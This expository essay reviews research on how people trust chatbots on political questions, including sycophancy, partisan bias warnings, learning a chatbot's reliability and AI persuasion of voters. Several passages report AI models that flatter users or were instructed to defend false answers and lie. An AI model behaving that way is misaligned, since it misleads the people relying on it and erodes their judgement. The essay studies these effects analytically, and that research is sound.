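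Citations seem to matter less on divisive political questions. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) analysed the responses of 66 American liberals and conservatives to answers on subjects such as abortion and gun laws. The researchers told ChatGPT to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, with or without three citations. On a seven-point scale, people's trust in the chatbot's competence was about 0.55 points higher, and their trust in its morality almost a point higher, when the answer fitted their politics than when it challenged them. Citations made no significant difference, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. Participants saw only screenshots of the answers, which would have made the sources harder to check.

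Moderate answers did about as well as those that took the participant's side. This fits Westwood and colleagues' finding that people prefer neutral answers, and suggests that a chatbot doesn't have to flatter people to gain their trust.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement is a good reason to trust a source only if a bad source would have been less likely to agree, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Chatbots often agree whichever way the question leans. Batista and Griffiths give the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer. It will probably say yes, as it would if the person had asked whether they are getting shorter.

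*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines how an AI's agreement with its users affects their trust in it. In an experiment described in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

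People whose chatbot took their side rated it 8% higher for competence and reliability and 9% higher for moral qualities such as integrity. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They rated their own behaviour in the quarrel as 25% more right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the flattering chatbot as for the critical one, so they seem to have applied the machine heuristic to a chatbot that was on their side from the start.

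Another 804 people read a written dilemma and a chatbot's reply to it. A friendlier tone, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", had no effect on who they thought was in the right. But it raised their trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, mainly when the reply told them they were wrong.

These experiments are about quarrels rather than policies, and they compare a chatbot that always takes the user's side with one that always condemns the user. People may have disliked the condemnation more than they enjoyed the flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a better comparison, a chatbot that takes no side, but it mainly concerns how people feel about human company afterwards.

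Experiments on opinions have had similar results. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk with a version of GPT-5 that argued for one side of a question, such as whether space exploration is worthwhile. People found the chatbot more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no effect. The researchers chose the chatbot's side at random, so the difference in trust can't be due to better chatbots happening to agree with people more often.

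Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. The experiments covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Rathje and colleagues attribute this effect to the one-sided facts the chatbots presented, but they attribute people's enjoyment of the chatbots to validation. A developer could therefore make a chatbot more polite about a user's opinions without having it omit the other side's evidence.

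Agreement can make users happier with a chatbot that serves them badly. The review *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them to believe something false or act against their values than to conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant.

### Telling people that a chatbot favours the other party

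A politically biased chatbot can sway people who lean the other way. In Fisher and colleagues' *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans made political decisions after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. The University of Washington reports that members of both parties leaned towards the biased chatbot they had used. For example, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot gave less of a budget to education and more to veterans and public safety, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*.

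Explicit warnings of a hostile bias make people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026). Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that the researchers classed as misconceptions because most academic economists reject them, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has a positive effect on "the amount and quality of affordable housing". Participants discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers told the model to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

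Before the conversation, participants saw one of three notices or none. The general notice said that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, and advised people to treat the answers as helpful rather than definitive. The partisan notice warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The stronger partisan notice added facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to that party. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

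The general notice had no detectable effect, but both partisan notices did.

| Notice | Average fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Persuasion lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Partisan | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Stronger partisan | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The stronger notice also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. But people who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party still moved by an average of 0.86 points, 72% as far as people who had read no notice.

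The notices worked on members of both parties. Without a notice, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but with a partisan notice this difference was no longer significant. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear sign that people's reactions depended on how partisan they were or how much they trusted AI. Each topic had too few participants to show how well the notices worked when the topic was rent control.

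The researchers considered two main ways the notices might have worked. People could have stopped paying attention once they knew the chatbot was on the other side, or they could have resisted its arguments. The researchers counted how many words each person wrote and had another language model compare the transcripts in pairs, judging which person was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had seen the stronger notice kept paying attention but resisted more. They wrote more and argued more, and there was little evidence that they became more dismissive.

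DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits best with motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that protect what their side believes. But someone who learns that an adviser may be biased also has a good reason to question its claims. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether people objected mainly to the chatbot's weaker arguments or to all of them equally. The notices also made fewer people willing to let ChatGPT challenge their opinions again, and slightly lowered general trust in chatbots.

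A political opponent of OpenAI could use either partisan notice. All the facts about Altman were true, but the researchers could present the same chatbot as hostile to Republicans or to Democrats by choosing which facts to show. The study used one short conversation with one model, and repeated attacks by politicians could have larger effects.

### Choosing a congenial chatbot

If people trust chatbots that agree with them, they may choose chatbots that share their politics. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people consistently chose to talk to an agreeable chatbot over one that challenged them. But the researchers set up that choice. The differences between real chatbots are less clear, and many have nothing to do with politics.

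The best evidence from everyday use comes from the social network X, where people can tag a chatbot under a post and ask if it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand analysed more than 1.6 million such requests made in 2025 to xAI's Grok or its rival Perplexity. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In a separate experiment, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's verdicts when they knew the source.

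These users may have chosen Grok for its reputation or its owner, not because they had compared its answers with Perplexity's. If they hoped for verdicts they would agree with, many will have been disappointed, because both chatbots rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Participants in Westwood's study who didn't know they were reading xAI's answers also found them left-leaning. A chatbot's answers can therefore differ a good deal from its political reputation.

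Companies could also deliberately build chatbots with different politics. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall suggests that models with informed but differing views might compete in a healthy way, or that billionaires might end up controlling what people read. He told Harrison that a choice of models would stop any one company from dictating values to everyone, but asked whether an AI that tells people only what they already believe is good for them.

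### Whether warnings improve judgement

A warning improves people's judgement if it makes them reject bad advice more than good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment can't show whether its partisan notices did this, because the chatbot always argued for the economists' view. If that view is right, the notices left people less well informed.

A rough calculation shows what would happen if a warning weakened true and false advice equally. Suppose 1,000 people each talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them, and the chatbot is right in 800 of the conversations. Suppose also that true and false arguments are equally persuasive, and that people reverse their views at the rates found in the experiment, which were 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger warning.

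| | No notice | Stronger partisan notice |
|---|---|---|
| People who switch to a true belief | 275 | 177 |
| People who switch to a false belief | 69 | 44 |

The notice would save 25 people from a mistake and leave 98 others with a mistake the chatbot would have corrected. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warning like this does more good than harm only when the chatbot is wrong more than half the time. The notice would be more useful if it made people resist false arguments more than true ones, but nobody has shown that partisan notices do this.

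People may ignore general warnings, as they did in this experiment. PsyPost reports that people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less swayed by the biased chatbots in Fisher and colleagues' study. This might mean that education helps, but those people could have differed in other ways. Being harder to sway is also useful only when the advice is bad.

Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, the AI's expressions of doubt lowered people's trust in it and made their own answers more accurate. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might also trust flattery less if a chatbot's interface pointed it out, but they did not test this. A useful warning might tell the voter that an answer about Measure E cites only one study of rents or leaves out newcomers to the city. She would then know what to check, which she could not learn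 from knowing who Sam Altman gives money to.

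## How trust changes with experience

A voter who asks about Measure E has probably asked the same chatbot about other things before, and each answer that turned out right or wrong could change how much she trusts the next one. Ideally, experience would calibrate her trust, making it higher where the chatbot is more reliable and lower where it is less so. For example, she might accept the election date it gives her, check its description of the ordinance, and treat its forecast of rents as a guess. Calibration differs from caution, because someone who never believes a reliable chatbot is also badly calibrated.

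### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists often study advice with a three-step design. A participant, called the judge, answers a question, receives an adviser's answer, and then answers again. The difference between her two answers shows how much she relied on the advice.

If the answers are numbers, researchers can measure reliance as "weight on advice", which is how far the judge moves toward the adviser's answer, divided by the distance between that answer and the judge's first one. Suppose the voter guesses that Measure E would cover 50% of the city's housing, the chatbot's estimate is 20%, and she settles on 41%. She has moved 9 of the 30 points, so her weight on advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its answer.

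*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health information, reviews research on how people respond to advice. People tend to favour their own opinion even when the advice is good, though less so when the adviser seems expert. They also become more confident after hearing advice, whether or not they take it, so a voter who rejects the chatbot's view of Measure E may still become surer of her own. Averages can hide what individuals do. One study found that people mostly either kept their first answer or switched to the adviser's. In that case, an average weight of 0.3 on the advice would mean that about three in ten people switched and the rest kept their answer.

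### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues used the judge-adviser design to test whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. Each question had only two possible answers, so they counted how often people's final answers matched the chatbot's.

In the first experiment, 123 American students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for a little over a minute per question on average. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it always defended the correct answer with some students, did so half the time with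 others, and never did with the rest. Students saw the correct answer after each of these conversations. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student, on a question the student felt unsure about.

The second experiment repeated this with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also made persuasion harder, because the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some of these students didn't talk with the chatbot and saw only a line stating its answer.

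| Share who switched to the chatbot's answer on the last question | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, student unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, student unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, student sure and correct | 67% | | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, student sure and correct | 38% | | 48% |
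| Experiment 3: feedback, one-line answer only | 25% | | 6% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, one-line answer only | 19% | | 16% |

When students received feedback, they relied much less on a chatbot that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

Even with feedback, calibration was far from perfect. In the first experiment, 61% of students accepted the chatbot's answer after it had been wrong four times out of four. That is clearly more than the 40% or so who would have been expected to switch by chance, given how unsure students were of their own answers. They rated this chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Many therefore relied on a chatbot they did not much trust, whereas other research describes "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make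 a mistake. A good record was also risky, because students whose chatbot had always been right until then accepted its last answer 96% of the time when that answer was false.

Comparing conversations with one-line answers helps separate trust in the chatbot from the effect of its arguments. Across the third experiment, students switched 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a single line. Much of the chatbot's influence therefore came from what it said to defend its answer. But its record also affected how students responded to one-line answers, and Jones and colleagues found no clear sign that this effect was larger in conversation. Students may have learned how reliable the chatbot's answers were, as they might with a thermometer, without forming a relationship with it.

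Students without feedback noticed some errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet even when students had often resisted a chatbot's false answers, it was no less persuasive at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

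### Whether trust is lost or earned

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, with an average age of about 37. All of them got feedback. Their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

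Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

The human advisers were non-experts who had to defend answers the researchers assigned, often without understanding them. Even when the assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Someone who sees that such an adviser was right may reasonably attribute that to luck.

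Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In first conversations, before GPT-5 had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. With a perfect record it persuaded only slightly more, 90%, and the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence that trust starts high is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't grow. GPT-5 had little room to improve on 83%, and the comparison was uneven because it was defending the truth in most of those first conversations but in only half of the last ones. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90%. In the third experiment, students who had seen the chatbot proven right four times followed it 67% of the time on the last question, compared with 38% for students whose chatbot had the same record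 but who never saw the correct answers. Proven success does seem to win over people who are sure of their own answer.

### Telling error from intent

After the first experiment, students rated how likely it was that the chatbot's false statements were mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. For the chatbot that was always wrong, the average rating was 5.7 out of 7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions to mislead. The researchers had told this chatbot to argue for false answers. The students knew something was badly wrong but couldn't tell which explanation was right.

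How the voter should respond depends on whether the chatbot is making honest mistakes or has been instructed to mislead her. A chatbot that makes honest mistakes will probably make more of them on harder questions, so she can believe it on easy ones. If a landlords' association has instructed the chatbot to mislead her about rent control, it may be accurate about everything else, including hard questions that don't affect landlords. She would then need to distrust it most on questions where the association has something to gain. If she takes its false claims about rents for honest mistakes, she may go on believing its account of the ordinance, because what the ordinance says looks like an easy question.

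### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung found that people could learn how accurate advisers were at a visual task without seeing the correct answers. One way to do this is to count how often an adviser agrees with you, giving more weight to agreement when you feel sure.

Some arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose the voter is right about a share p of yes-or-no questions, an adviser is right about a share q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

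pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If a citizen is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 66% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree with her on 54%. But if she is right only half the time, every adviser will agree with her on half the questions, however accurate it is.

This helps explain why Jones and colleagues' students learned nothing without feedback. By design, the students were wrong on half the questions in the first four conversations, and the chatbot agreed with them half the time, regardless of how accurate it was. Outside the laboratory, people would have slightly more evidence. They may also spot an absurd answer, such as a claim that a typical flat in Redwood City rents for $300 a month.

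Agreement is a poor guide, however, if the adviser shares the voter's biases or adapts its answers to her. If she judged advisers by agreement, she would rate a sycophantic chatbot that always agreed with her above any honest adviser. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) tested whether people choose advisers that agree with them. In nine experiments with 360 people, participants tried out two computerised advisers and then chose which to consult. The results below are for questions about the dates of historical events.

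| Choice of adviser | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeable | 49% | 83% |

People strongly preferred the accurate adviser to the agreeable one when they received feedback. Without feedback, they had no overall preference, and the shares of 45%, 49% and 52% were all statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Some individuals, however, always chose the accurate adviser, and others always chose the agreeable one.

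People needed a lot of practice to recognise the more accurate adviser without feedback. In one task, they judged which of two boxes contained more dots. After 60 trials with each adviser, four times as many as in the first two rows of the table, they chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time. Few people will get that much practice with a chatbot on a policy issue such as housing.

### What follows for policy questions

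Jones and colleagues say that decisive feedback may never arrive on some matters, including political ones. The argument would be that if the chatbot is wrong, the Redwood City voter will go on relying on it as much as she did at first, because people reduce their reliance on a bad chatbot only when they learn that it was wrong. She won't learn whether it was right about rents before she votes, and possibly not for years afterwards, if ever.

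The second step is sound for forecasts, as the dispute over Santa Ana shows, and for value judgments. It is not sound for a chatbot's description of the ordinance, because the voter can check that the same day.

The evidence for the first step is narrower. The questions were puzzles with right answers, and the only participants who went without feedback were students at one American university. They had five short conversations in a single session, with no reward for accuracy. People who use a chatbot for months may notice contradictions or read about its failures. Jones and colleagues say it isn't clear how well their results apply to subjects such as politics, where people hold views tied to their identity. They also tested only two extremes, giving participants either an authoritative answer or none.

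In politics, people often get feedback from a source that may be wrong. Suppose one chatbot is right about 80% of claims on housing and another about 50%. If the voter could check each claim against the truth, about 40 claims from each would usually be enough to tell the chatbots apart. But suppose she checks them against a campaign leaflet that is right 60% of the time and whose errors are independent of the chatbots' errors. By the formula above, the leaflet will agree with the better chatbot on 56% of claims and with the worse one on 50%, so she would need more than 1,000 claims from each. A chatbot that simply repeated the leaflet would get a perfect score on this check, even though it would be right only 60% of the time.

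The experiments do not show that people rely heavily on chatbots for politics from the start. Jones and colleagues' chatbots moved people's confidence by as much as 48 percentage points, while typical studies of AI persuasion, many on policy or ethical questions, find shifts of about 5 to 15 points. A partisan who has heard that a chatbot favours the other side may well begin with little trust in it. Without feedback, that distrust would last too, even if the chatbot were good. The lesson that applies best to contested policy questions is that first impressions can last, whether they are too favourable or too harsh.

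Voters without a firm opinion may be the most vulnerable to false arguments from AI advisers. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that, among people who started out 90% confident in their own answer, chatbots were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Among people who started out 50% confident, the difference was only about one point. If the same is true of policy questions, someone with no view on rent control, who is also the person most likely to ask about it, would have little protection against a false argument.

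### From everyday questions to politics

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence of which experts to trust, and a chatbot can easily build one on recipes, spelling and train times. If success on these questions makes people trust it about politics, daily use could slowly increase its political influence without anyone intending it.

Evidence from outside politics suggests that people are fairly selective about when they generalise from one of an AI's answers to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a second estimate. The questions came from 79 tests in subjects including mathematics, law and literature.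 For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate at all. If the same holds for policy questions, a chatbot's good answer about cooking should do little to make people trust it on rent control.

But each participant in this study saw one answer at a time from an unnamed model, whereas many small effects could add up over a year of daily help from the same chatbot. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got feedback did carry a record over from one question to another, including between physics and probability, though they may have thought of all the puzzles as one kind of task. Enock and Margetts found similar levels of trust on subjects as different as elections and health, which also fits the idea of a general impression, though their survey can't show where this trust came from.

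There is some evidence that trust may transfer in the opposite direction, with a bad reputation in politics affecting other subjects. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's economics experiment, the partisan notices slightly lowered trust in chatbots for reliable information "on topics you care about". This doesn't show that a good reputation elsewhere helps in politics. A direct test would give some people weeks of accurate help with everyday tasks, give others none, and then compare how much each group relied on the same chatbot for advice about a ballot measure.

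If trust carries over from one subject to another, a better chatbot could leave people with more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues make this point about language models in general. As an invented example, suppose an older chatbot is right about voting procedures 90% of the time and about rents 50% of the time. Its mistakes on procedures discourage a voter from asking it about rents, so 10% of the answers she gets are wrong. A newer chatbot is right 99% and 60% of the time. Its accuracy on procedures leads her to trust it on rents too, so she asks about both subjects equally often, and about 20% of its answers are wrong. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on how she would otherwise have learned about rents. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models of the time. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions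 people chose to give them, because short interactions made people overconfident about what those models could do.

Everyday accuracy is also better evidence of a chatbot's competence than of its maker's interests. A company that wanted to mislead people about rent control would still want its chatbot to get recipes right. Years of good recipes would give the voter some reason to think the chatbot can summarise a document, but almost no reason to think nobody has slanted its account of Measure E.

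### Whether people who trust an AI look at its evidence

Voters can get one kind of feedback immediately by checking whether a source supports what a chatbot says about it. *Show me the evidence* reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people each assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The verdicts were right half the time. Participants could see two documents the system had used on the same screen, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

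Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other websites, between 10% and 28% did so. The researchers think having the documents on the same screen made checking easier. But participants also knew their task was to assess claims, unlike someone casually asking a chatbot about rents.

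Explanations seemed to replace some of this reading. When the system gave only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% of participants opened every document. When it also explained its verdict in prose, 55% to 57% did, depending on the type of explanation. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so their users may feel less need to look at the sources.

People who trusted the system more used its evidence less, but the link was fairly weak. The correlation was −0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so trust accounted for about 8% of the variation in how often people used the evidence. Trust correlated positively with using the system's explanations (0.26) and with following its verdicts (0.43). The last figure needs some caution because the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups that make up the sample, and the two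 results can hardly both be right.

It is also unclear whether distrust led participants to check the system's claims or checking led them to distrust it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the researchers measured trust after the task, and anyone who read the documents carefully would have found that many of the verdicts were wrong. Checking could therefore have lowered trust, and well-calibrated trust should fall when a system is wrong half the time.

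People can misjudge evidence even when they read it themselves. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. The precise figures in the Santa Ana study might likewise make it seem credible to a voter who didn't know who had paid for it.

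## How AI sources persuade

A precise statistic can change a voter's mind even if she knows nothing about its source. To find out how much of a chatbot's influence comes from trust in it and how much from its message, researchers have the same chatbot argue in different ways, or they attribute the same argument to different sources.

### What makes a chatbot's arguments more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, describe three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant in the treatment group rated statements about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, talked to a model told to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference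 between the two groups' final ratings. This difference averaged 9.4 points across conditions.

All the persuaders were AI models, so people's general view of AI can't explain why some did better than others.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
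| Choosing replies that a second model predicts will persuade | 2.3 (open models), 0.6 (companies' own models) |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had tuned them all in the same way. Among models tuned by companies, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Post-training, the tuning a model goes through after it has learned to predict text, seems to matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, but the newer one shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points and the older one by 8.6. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

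The researchers also did their own post-training, using a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. A landlords' association would therefore not need a large AI company's help to build a persuasive chatbot.

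Instructions mattered about as much. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two well-known campaigning techniques did worse than the general instruction to be persuasive. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Moral reframing appeals to the listener's own values, for example by telling a conservative that a rent cap keeps families together.

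Personalisation made chatbots little more persuasive, even when they were given the person's age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion. But a chatbot without this information still responds to what the person writes, so the experiments do not rule out that answering someone's actual objection persuades better than a stock reply.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interaction either, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Part of that advantage may come from the amount of material rather than the back-and-forth, since nine minutes of conversation can cover more than 200 words.

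Writing in the language of the reader's own party doesn't seem to make an AI much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive overall when it imitated the reader's party than when it wrote normally, and its normal messages beat those of professional political consultants by 2 to 3 points. This is a weak test of trust in one's own side, though, because readers identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time.

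### Information density

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. This count includes statements such as "Measure E would cover about 20% of the city's housing" but not opinions such as "rent control is unfair." A language model extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its counts for a sample of messages were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

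The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions they tried, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The combinations of model, tuning and instructions that they expected to persuade best made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and moved people 15.9 points instead of 9.4. At 0.3 points each, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. More of the claims made by these combinations were also false.

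That arithmetic holds only if the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions, not the number of claims it made, and instructions that lead a model to use more evidence may also lead it to write longer or better organised replies. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion, leaving more than half unexplained.

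### Contests with human experts

If persuasion depends on facts, a chatbot should have an advantage over people because it can produce facts faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

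The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The other persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

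| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

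The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how their earlier conversations had shifted people's opinions, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their 1-point gain in persuasiveness could be due to chance. The table's figures for the AI's lead over the two groups of debaters are not quite comparable, because they use different estimates of the AI's own effect. The debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after, when each comparison is made within the same experiment.

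The coached debaters matched the AI when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' own. Normally, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

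Participants rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less, while their enjoyment and their sense that it understood them fell by only 6 or 7 points. These ratings suggest that the slower AI had mainly become less informative. It also seemed 7.5 points more human, but if that made it more persuasive at all, the effect did not make up for the missing information.

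Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs. This is good evidence that information contributes to persuasion, but averages for 13 groups can fit a pattern more closely than individual conversations do, and a short, slow reply differs from a long, fast one in more than how many claims it contains.

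Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations of why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, which for the Redwood City voter might be what the ordinance would cost the city. She might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. She may then decide that the chatbot knows the subject and believe the claims she can't check, so the message would persuade her partly by making her trust the chatbot.

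### Conversations about real elections

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, it moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

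In the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted more, by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

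They also found large effects when they tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which is closer to the Redwood City voter's situation. People often have weaker opinions about a ballot measure than about a famous politician, so they are easier to persuade. Similarly, Americans may have changed their views less than Canadians and Poles because they had already heard so much about Trump and Harris.

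According to Nature Asia (2025), the voters who took part knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They had reason to discount what it told them, but their views shifted anyway. People can evidently be open to an adviser's arguments without thinking it impartial. But these voters may still have trusted the chatbot's facts, just as a juror who knows whose side a lawyer is on may assume that the documents he reads out are real.

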